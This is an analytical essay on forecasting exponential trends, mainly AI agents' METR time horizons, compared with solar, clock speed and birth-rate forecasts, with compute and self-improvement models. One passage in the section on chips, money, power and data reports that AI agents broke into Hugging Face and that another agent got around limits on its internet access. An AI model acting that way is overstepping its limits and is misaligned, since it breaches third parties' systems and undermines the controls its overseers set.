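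Solar growth has also slowed since. Yearly installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and the IEA expects them to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW (Øvrebø, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, 2026). The main cause is China, which accounted for over 60% of new capacity in 2025. That year it began requiring solar producers to sell their power on the open market, where prices are far lower than what they used to get. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) also mentions policy changes in the United States and Pakistan.

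This time some forecasters were too optimistic. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 753 GW of solar installations in 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). By the end of November 2026 the firm expected 556 GW, so its first figure was about 35% higher.

Total solar capacity is still rising, but no longer at the old exponential rate. It tripled in four years to reach 3,000 GW in early 2026, doubling about every two and a half years. Adding 556 GW to that is growth of 19%, a doubling time of about four years. In a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the IEA second in his list of people who saw s-curves too early, and wrote that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, a claim that was already out of date.

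The IEA now expects 632 GW of new solar capacity in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure, so its forecast is again flat. BloombergNEF forecasts 658 GW, which is nearly as flat, because it says several large markets are close to saturation and solar plants have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, expects 864 GW.

Understanding why a technology gets cheaper may help less than Koomey's argument suggests. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on cumulative production with those based only on time. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, and when one kind missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

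### Birth rates, airspeed and clock speed

The third example on Alexander's list is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The rates have kept falling steadily, while each new UN projection has them level off almost immediately. The UN had a reason to expect this, since very low birth rates had partly recovered in several European countries in the 2000s, and its method draws on such cases. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, so the decline has to slow at some point, but that is no reason to expect it to slow in the year the projection is made. Alexander notes that South Korea's rate may have levelled off in 2025, while the rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

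Alexander's example of a trend that did flatten is airspeed. The record rose through several generations of engine, each taking over as the previous one reached its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, the current record, which an American spy plane, the SR-71, set in 1976. Alexander thinks that a good engineer could have worked out where the last type of engine would reach its limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one.

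The economist would have given the more important half of the answer. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, flew at twice the SR-71's speed in 1967, but its flights do not count towards the record because it took off attached to a bomber. Much faster flight was therefore possible before the record stopped rising, but hardly anyone had a use for it at the price.

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs each second, stopped growing exponentially for a physical reason. Intel's chips went from 5 million steps a second in 1978 to 3 billion in 2002, doubling about every two and a half years. At that pace, today's chips would run at well over a trillion, but the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 billion.

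Engineers could foresee that clock speeds would stall. Smaller transistors had long needed less voltage, which kept heat under control as speeds rose, but this was ceasing to be true. In 2001, Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that if the trend continued, chips would within a few years give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel still planned much faster chips, but in 2004 it gave up on a version of its main processor that would have run at 4 billion steps per second. Computers continued to improve because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Extrapolating the number of transistors on a chip would have worked well for many more years, while extrapolating clock speed would have been badly wrong.

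Such cases can support opposite lessons, depending on which ones are chosen. Alexander chose his list to show people predicting a slowdown too early, so all the predictions on it were wrong. An equally long list of exponentials that fell short of expectations could start with airspeed, clock speed and nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond point out that a forecast based on nuclear power's growth up to 1980 would have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015. The IEA, which was too pessimistic about solar, was also too optimistic about nuclear. Its 2010 *Outlook* forecast 470 GW of nuclear capacity in 2017, but DW gives the actual figure as 353 GW. Some critics it quotes suspect political pressure from governments that favour nuclear power and fossil fuels.

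The good predictions of a slowdown differ from the bad ones in how well the forecaster had checked the proposed cause. Gelsinger could calculate how hot the chips would get. The IEA expected a lack of new policies to slow solar, but solar had already been growing for years under the policies the IEA assumed would continue.

### How forecasts of AI have done

In March 2025, METR published its estimate that time horizons double every seven months. Extending Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon at that pace gives a little over three hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model's time horizon at 12 hours. The trend continued, but the forecast was too low by a factor of almost four on METR's standard figures.

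This error is ordinary by the standards of other technologies. METR's time horizon has grown faster than costs fell for any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, even DNA sequencing, and they found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. If that relationship holds at this speed and for capabilities as well as costs, which is a big assumption, the typical error of a one-year forecast from a six-year record is a factor of 2.8 in either direction. About one forecast in five would miss by at least as much as this one did.

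Schrittwieser made his forecasts six months after METR. He expected models to be able to work on their own for eight hours by the middle of 2026. Time horizons would have had to double about every six months from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025, slightly faster than METR's long-run trend, which would have reached eight hours in late August 2026. On METR's standard measure, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. So he was right, if an eight-hour time horizon counts as working for eight hours. At 80% reliability, time horizons are several times shorter, and probably no model had reached eight hours by the middle of the year.

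His second prediction, that a model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, relies on GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in nine industries. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

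When Schrittwieser wrote, the best model on the test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so his prediction came true early on that test.

The percentages sound more impressive than they are, because they include ties. A model exactly as good as the experts would score 50% if the graders always chose a winner and 100% if they always called a tie. OpenAI also ran the test on its own models. More importantly, each task comes with complete instructions and the necessary files, whereas much of an expert's job is finding out what the task is. METR's November 2026 results, in which models did worse on work that needed judgment, suggest this makes a large difference. Matching experts on GDPval is therefore a much weaker achievement than matching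 them at their jobs, and Schrittwieser's wording could mean either.

The third prediction, that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027, has a year left. It will be hard to prove wrong because it sets no thresholds for "frequently" or "many". Someone could argue from GDPval that it has already come true.

Forecasters as a group have been too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared recent benchmark results with its surveys of AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record, and concluded that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The comparison is good evidence about forecasts of benchmark scores, which developers have a strong incentive to raise, but weaker evidence about forecasts of AI's effects on the world. Ge and colleagues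 also underestimated progress with their s-curve, which had a ceiling of under four hours.

Some forecasts have instead been too fast. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes progress speeding up as AI systems take over more of the research. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace. If that ratio held, events that the scenario places two years after its publication would take three. AI progress as a whole has so far been slower than this accelerating forecast, although METR's time horizon has grown faster than steady exponential growth at the seven-month pace.

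## What drives the growth, and what could slow or speed it

Gelsinger foresaw the limit on clock speeds because he knew what the trend depended on. A forecaster who understands the causes of AI progress might likewise see a change coming before it shows in METR's data. This helps only if the causes are easier to forecast than the progress itself. Some of them are, because companies order chips and plan data centres years ahead.

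The most important cause is probably compute, the amount of calculation used to develop a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth slows, the time horizon's growth may slow too, however steady it has been so far.

### From compute to time horizons

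Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how large the effect would be. Their model begins with

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that goes into training the model, and A is the efficiency of the developer's algorithms. Doubling A gives the same time horizon for half the training compute. F can be any smooth function.

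Algorithms improve because developers run experiments, which also need compute:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when developers run more experiments, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows at a steady rate, this fraction rises when A grows too slowly to keep up, which speeds up A's growth, and falls when A grows too fast, which slows it down. A's growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times E's, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any gap from that rate closes within months.

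Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon grows when A × C grows by 1%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The 1 in the bracket represents the effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, and its doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

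This result holds only if γ stays the same as models improve. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by 37%. Doubling all compute lengthens it by 85%, once algorithms have improved in response.

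They also tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The time horizons were rough estimates because the researchers inferred many of them from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally does.

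The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest ones. After an adjustment for this, the single slope explained 95% of the variation. But a curve that bends downwards explained 97%, so γ may fall as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covered only two model families and showed some sign of a bend.

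### A slowdown after 2028

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at the same rate as before. Compute then grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. If γ does fall, the delays are longer still, and even a one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by seven years instead of two.

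A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth they require comes after it. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone expected at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one expected at the start of 2031 would arrive three years late.

A slowdown in compute growth cannot delay a milestone that models reach before it starts. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033. METR has since measured Claude Opus 4.6, and starting from its time horizon, models could reach one month by spring 2028 even at the older pace. That is about when Whitfill and colleagues expect compute growth to slow, so their 2033 date looks too late unless the slowdown comes sooner than OpenAI planned. The slowdown is more likely to delay the 80% milestone, because 80% horizons are four to six times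 shorter, or at least two doublings behind.

The recent pace is also hard to reconcile with the model. If the time horizon's growth rate is about 0.9 times that of compute, as the estimates above imply, a doubling time of four months would need compute to grow about tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3-fold a year for the world's AI chips. They also say that data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so nobody outside the companies can rule out that a few developers' compute grew much faster. It seems more likely that algorithms improved faster than the model allows, or that developers' heavy use of tasks a program can grade raised γ for the kind of work METR tests.

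A bigger gap is that the equation for algorithms leaves out researchers, both human and AI. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly, so that halving the growth of compute lowers the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter far more, because they might find better algorithms without more chips, and better algorithms would produce better AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume no such loop and say their model holds only until one begins.

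### Chips, money, power and data

The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, according to a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs will need a growing share of those chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Developers could enlarge their final training runs for a time by cutting back on experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model. But in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve more slowly when a developer spends less compute on experiments.

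Funding may limit the growth of compute before chip supply does. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of current US GDP. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment funds most of the developers' spending. If investors lost confidence, the growth of compute could therefore slow well before it reached any physical limit.

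Power mainly limits how fast data centres can grow, because companies can add power stations and grid connections but need years to do it. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the four companies' spending plans for 2026 alone.

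Training data are harder to assess because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on them. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of existing text gives a one-time gain. Developers can keep producing new practice tasks for the later stages of training, perhaps with AI's help. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the supply of data among the things forecasters are unsure of, since researchers keep finding ways around shortages and nobody knows how long that can continue. Practice tasks are easiest to produce where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding. A shortage of data would therefore probably hold back other kinds of work first, and METR's time horizon might be among the last measures to show it.

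Companies can also choose to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

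Pauses as short as two weeks hardly affect the trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it 8% shorter than it would have been, which is far too small a difference for METR to detect, and competitors keep working in the meantime. If the whole industry stopped for a year, it would lose three doublings, leaving the time horizon an eighth as long as it would have been.

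Together, these limits make a gradual slowdown more likely than a sudden stop. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa assumes such a slowdown, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029, twofold in 2030, and 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, these rates would mean the time horizon doubles about every 10 months, 14 months and three and a half years, respectively.

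### When AI does the research

AI systems that help with AI research could speed up growth. Anthropic reports that AI already speeds up its work, but says that a system able to design its own successor without people does not yet exist and is not inevitable. The size of the effect is unclear. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

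They ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. This is hard to achieve because ideas get harder to find. In the estimates they use, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so they assume that research effort must triple whenever efficiency does to keep up the pace.

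Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's Capabilities Index. If those seven points were enough to triple research effort, with no extra people or chips, progress would continue at a constant rate. Each point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. If the increase were larger, progress would accelerate by itself, and if it were smaller, progress would gradually slow down unless other inputs kept growing.

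Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Even if staff are now four times as productive, the gain is only about 9% per point, so seven points would not quite double research effort, let alone triple it. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

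This is a reasonable reading of weak data, but changes in two of the numbers could easily alter it. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the benefit probably came mostly at the end. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain is already above the threshold. The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below even the 9% average. However, research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

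Feedback can also speed up the trend without being self-sustaining. At 9% per point, each gain in algorithmic efficiency would lead to another a little over half as large, and so on, for a total of more than twice the original gain. As long as people and chips kept increasing, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as without AI's help.

The loop could also run into obstacles that don't show up in its average strength. If AI reduces the compute needed for only one of two necessary steps, and each step accounts for half the compute, the total can never fall by more than half. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such obstacles to produce growth spurts that fade. The loop also only requires AI to be good at AI research, so coding and mathematics might accelerate while work that is harder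 to check does not. But Whitfill and Cunningham write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one of these obstacles is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because the more agents and compute a company puts on a problem, the more of their work is repetition. Progress on Epoch's index already looks more linear than exponential, but the same pattern in the time horizon would be a sharp break from METR's record.

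Even strong feedback need not make growth reach infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity on any date. If developers need weeks to train each new model and cannot keep shortening that time, the feedback loop can still run fast, but growth will not reach infinity on any date.

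### If each doubling is easier than the last

The time horizon might also grow faster than exponentially even without AI's help with research, because each doubling might take less progress than the one before. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, allows for this. It starts from METR's trend and also adjusts for slower growth in inputs, which slows the trend, and for AI's help with research, which speeds it up.

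The AI Futures Project defends this in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Like Kwa, the group expects a fully general AI to have an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. It also argues that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute one may require new knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires more of the same skill at managing long projects. Once an AI has that skill, its time horizon should grow quickly.

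The table shows how much this matters, starting from a doubling time of seven months. For simplicity, it applies the reduction to calendar time, while the AI Futures Model applies it to effective compute (A × C in Whitfill and colleagues' notation).

| Each doubling takes | Next three doublings | Next ten doublings | Infinite time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 21 months | 70 months | Never |
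| 5% less time | 20 months | 56 months | After 11 years 8 months |
| 10% less time | 19 months | 46 months | After 5 years 10 months |
| 15% less time | 18 months | 37 months | After 3 years 11 months |

After three doublings, the rows differ by at most three months, a gap too small for METR's measurements to detect reliably. But in one row the time horizon becomes infinite within four years, and in another it never does. This is why Kwa warned in his note for METR that changing this parameter alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for an AI that fully replaces a company's programmers from 2028 to 2050.

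Neither the slogan that all exponentials become sigmoids nor the argument from infinite time horizons predicts when the trend will bend. The argument about long tasks is more useful because it identifies where to look for the bend, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to test it on. The AI Futures Project expects the effect only on measures that compare AI with human working time. It expects each doubling of effective compute to keep adding the same number of points on Epoch's index.

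Kwa's model in METR's February note doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it allows growth faster than exponential only if the inputs grow that way. In the model, people do only the research that AI can't yet do, so if AI can do a fraction f of the research, the human work goes 1/(1 - f) times as fast. Kwa guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, even though growth in compute slows after 2029. He calls the inputs educated guesses, so the date deserves little weight. But the model shows that forecasts of very capable AI in the early 2030s don't depend on the time horizon growing faster than exponentially.

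### Will new methods keep arriving?

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict that AI will do research better than the best humans before 2036, unless people deliberately slow progress or it stalls. In his view, it would stall if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better design for AI models, and companies ran out of new ways to turn spending into performance. Companies have found several ways so far. They trained models on more text, then on people's ratings of answers, then on tasks that agents carry out, and they also let models use more compute while answering. Kwa thinks one or two more could keep progress going, much as new components do in Ge and colleagues' theorem about multiplied s-curves.

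In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to estimate how often new paradigms appear. He lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so Lindy's law suggests about nine more until the next advance of that size, with a 25% chance of one within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, he estimates 16 years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

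The gaps on this list get shorter, but that may be partly because recent advances are easier to remember than old ones of the same size. Very few of the advances were as large as the transformer or deep learning, and 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning. Alexander points out that even if discoveries get harder, fields also attract more researchers, which has tended to keep the time between advances about constant. That may not last in AI. In Kwa's model, the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year, so AI systems doing research would have to make up the difference.

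Alexander also argues that companies have no reason to gamble on a new method while the current one still improves with scale. If it stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried ideas they already had, and then progress would resume from where it left off. The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 fits this account, because METR's trend continued without a visible break. But his argument depends on one of those ideas working, and on investors continuing to pay while companies find out which. The airspeed record stalled because no one was willing to pay to break it.

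Progress in methods depends partly on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs, so a better algorithm may be of little use until a company has enough chips for such a run. Companies also need compute to test new ideas. If compute growth slows around 2028, the number of experiments they can run will grow more slowly too, possibly just when they need a new method.

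## Why steady progress looks flat until it nears human level

People can overlook a trend for years. The Hacker News commenter's second point was that AI seems to stand still until it suddenly passes human level. METR's trend line shows no such jump, and its slope on a logarithmic scale is similar whether models can do seconds or hours of work.

Steady progress can look flat for three reasons. A linear chart squeezes the early doublings into almost no height, which a logarithmic chart fixes. Pass-or-fail scoring gives a model no credit for completing most of a task, whichever chart is used. People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they know the growth rate.

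### The height of the chart

To get from GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds in 2019 to one of eight hours, models had to improve 14,400-fold, or just under 14 doublings. GPT-4 reached 3.5 minutes in 2023, which was almost half of the doublings but less than 1% of eight hours. On a linear chart 10 centimetres tall, with eight hours at the top, GPT-4 is 0.7 millimetres above the bottom. The last doubling, from four hours to eight, takes up half the chart.

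Kucharski gives the example of a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium would be full after 46 minutes, but seven minutes earlier it would still be less than 1% full.

Where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on the height of the chart. If the top of the chart were four minutes instead of eight hours, GPT-4 would be near the top, and the curve would appear to have shot up in 2023. An exponential has no inherent takeoff point, but it seems to take off near human level because people set the top of the chart there.

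### One eight-hour task

People who judge AI by trying it see whether it succeeded, not its time horizon. METR's original suite includes seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. A model that scores slightly below this mark fails, as does a model that makes no progress.

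METR's success curve roughly shows how the pass rate on an eight-hour task changes as the time horizon grows. The table uses a typical steepness, β = 0.86, for every model. Its success rates are calculated from the formula, not measured by METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Implied success on an eight-hour task | Percentage points gained per doubling since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
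| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 14% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 41% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 59% | 15 |

Of the four horizons, only the one for Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction. Its uncorrected horizon of 14.5 hours would give a success rate of 63%.

From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled about four times, and the implied success rate rose by 13 percentage points. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled slightly fewer times, but the success rate rose by 44 percentage points. The second period was also half as long, so part of the apparent speed-up was real.

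Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by about 1.8. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, a doubling adds less than one percentage point to its success rate. Around 50%, it adds about 15 points, and close to 100% it again adds very little.

Extending success rates in a straight line therefore gives absurd forecasts. By the same formula, GPT-2 would succeed on an eight-hour task about once in 3,800 attempts. A straight line through GPT-2's and GPT-4's success rates would reach 50% around 2165. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) warns that this mistake could put forecast success decades or even centuries away for tasks that current systems do very poorly.

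But the rise is sudden only compared with the long flat stretch before it. Going from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in the odds of success, or about 7.4 doublings of the horizon, from 37 minutes to 103 hours. Opus 4.6 is still about three doublings short of 103 hours. The full 7.4 doublings would take 4.3 years at seven months each, or 2.5 years at four months each, so someone following the success rate closely would have years of warning.

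Most people do not follow language model progress closely. An engineer who gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an eight-hour task in February 2025 would probably have seen it fail. A year later, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not have succeeded at the same task. A short note on jzhao.xyz describes the mistake as assuming that models are still far below human level because they have approached it slowly, when they are in fact close to passing it.

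The success rate on an individual task can also rise faster than the average. GPT-5's 50% average, for example, came largely from combining tasks it could do with tasks it could not. On a single task, the switch from almost always failing to almost always succeeding may take far fewer than 7.4 doublings.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simpler formula with a steeper rise. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

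p = 2^(-t/h)

where h is again the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, and doubling the agent's horizon takes the square root of that chance. A 1% chance therefore rises to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93% over six doublings of the horizon. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.5 doublings, which is 2.6 years if the horizon doubles every seven months and 1.5 years if it doubles every four.

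The table applies Ord's formula to the same four models. These figures too are implied, not measured.

| Model | One-minute task | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.9% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.8% | 88% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.9% | 94% | 63% |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the success rate on one-minute tasks rises by one percentage point, while the rate on eight-hour tasks rises from almost zero to 63%. Both changes come from the same improvement, a roughly twelvefold fall in the chance of failing each minute. Under this formula, if the time horizon doubles every seven months, the failure rate per minute halves every seven months.

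The same thing happens in any task with many steps that must all go right. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability q^n. With 100 steps, raising q from 90% to 95% halves the errors per step, but the agent still fails the task more than 99% of the time. Raising q from 98% to 99.5% increases the task's success rate from 13% to 61%.

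Ord's evidence is that his curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does, with one parameter per model instead of two. He judged this from the charts and calls for a formal test. His formula gives an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a quarter and a sixth, which favours METR's gentler curve for the suite as a whole. However, tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them would make the overall curve gentler even if every task followed Ord's formula.

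The assumption that one failed step ruins the task is too strict when an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. The comparison is rough because o1's failures were on harder tasks, but pass-or-fail scoring would give all 63 runs a zero.

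People succeed at long tasks more often than Ord's formula predicts. In METR's timed attempts, they succeeded at 90-minute tasks about half the time. If their failure rate were constant, as the formula assumes, they would succeed at 12-hour tasks only 0.4% of the time, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, though a mixture of stronger and weaker participants could produce the same pattern.

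This also affects where human level lies. If METR's participants succeeded on between 20% and 50% of eight-hour tasks, models' success rate on those tasks passed through that whole range between February 2025 and February 2026, by either formula. But the participants were new to the tasks, and an employer may expect much more of experienced staff. If a job needs 99% reliability, Ord's formula implies that models will reach it about six doublings of the time horizon after they reach 50%, which would take another two years even at the recent pace.

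### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued about a similar pattern since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large language models have and small ones lack. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, at which point scores rose sharply. This work compares models by size or training compute instead of release date, but the same question applies of whether the models' ability jumps or the scoring makes steady progress look like a jump.

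Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that much of the apparent suddenness comes from how tests are scored. Their explanation uses the formula q^n again. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit answer and counts it as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic.

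*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When scoring counted how many pieces of each answer were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the jump turned into a smooth improvement. Asking many more questions also helped, because a short test cannot distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that never does. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

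Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also produced a jump in image models' scores by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off. They did not claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly, and later work suggests that models sometimes do.

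*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, a measure that can rise gradually. The scores still began to rise only after the model's overall error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers that set each model's starting state. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score.

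As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trains only one model of each size would see a jump at the first size where the model happened to succeed. So the jump can be real even though the chance that a model succeeds changes smoothly with size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, traced sudden jumps in skill to changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. They studied saved copies of small language models from different stages of training, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Each jump coincided with a change in attention, and copying the new attention patterns into the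 version saved just before the jump gave it most of the skill.

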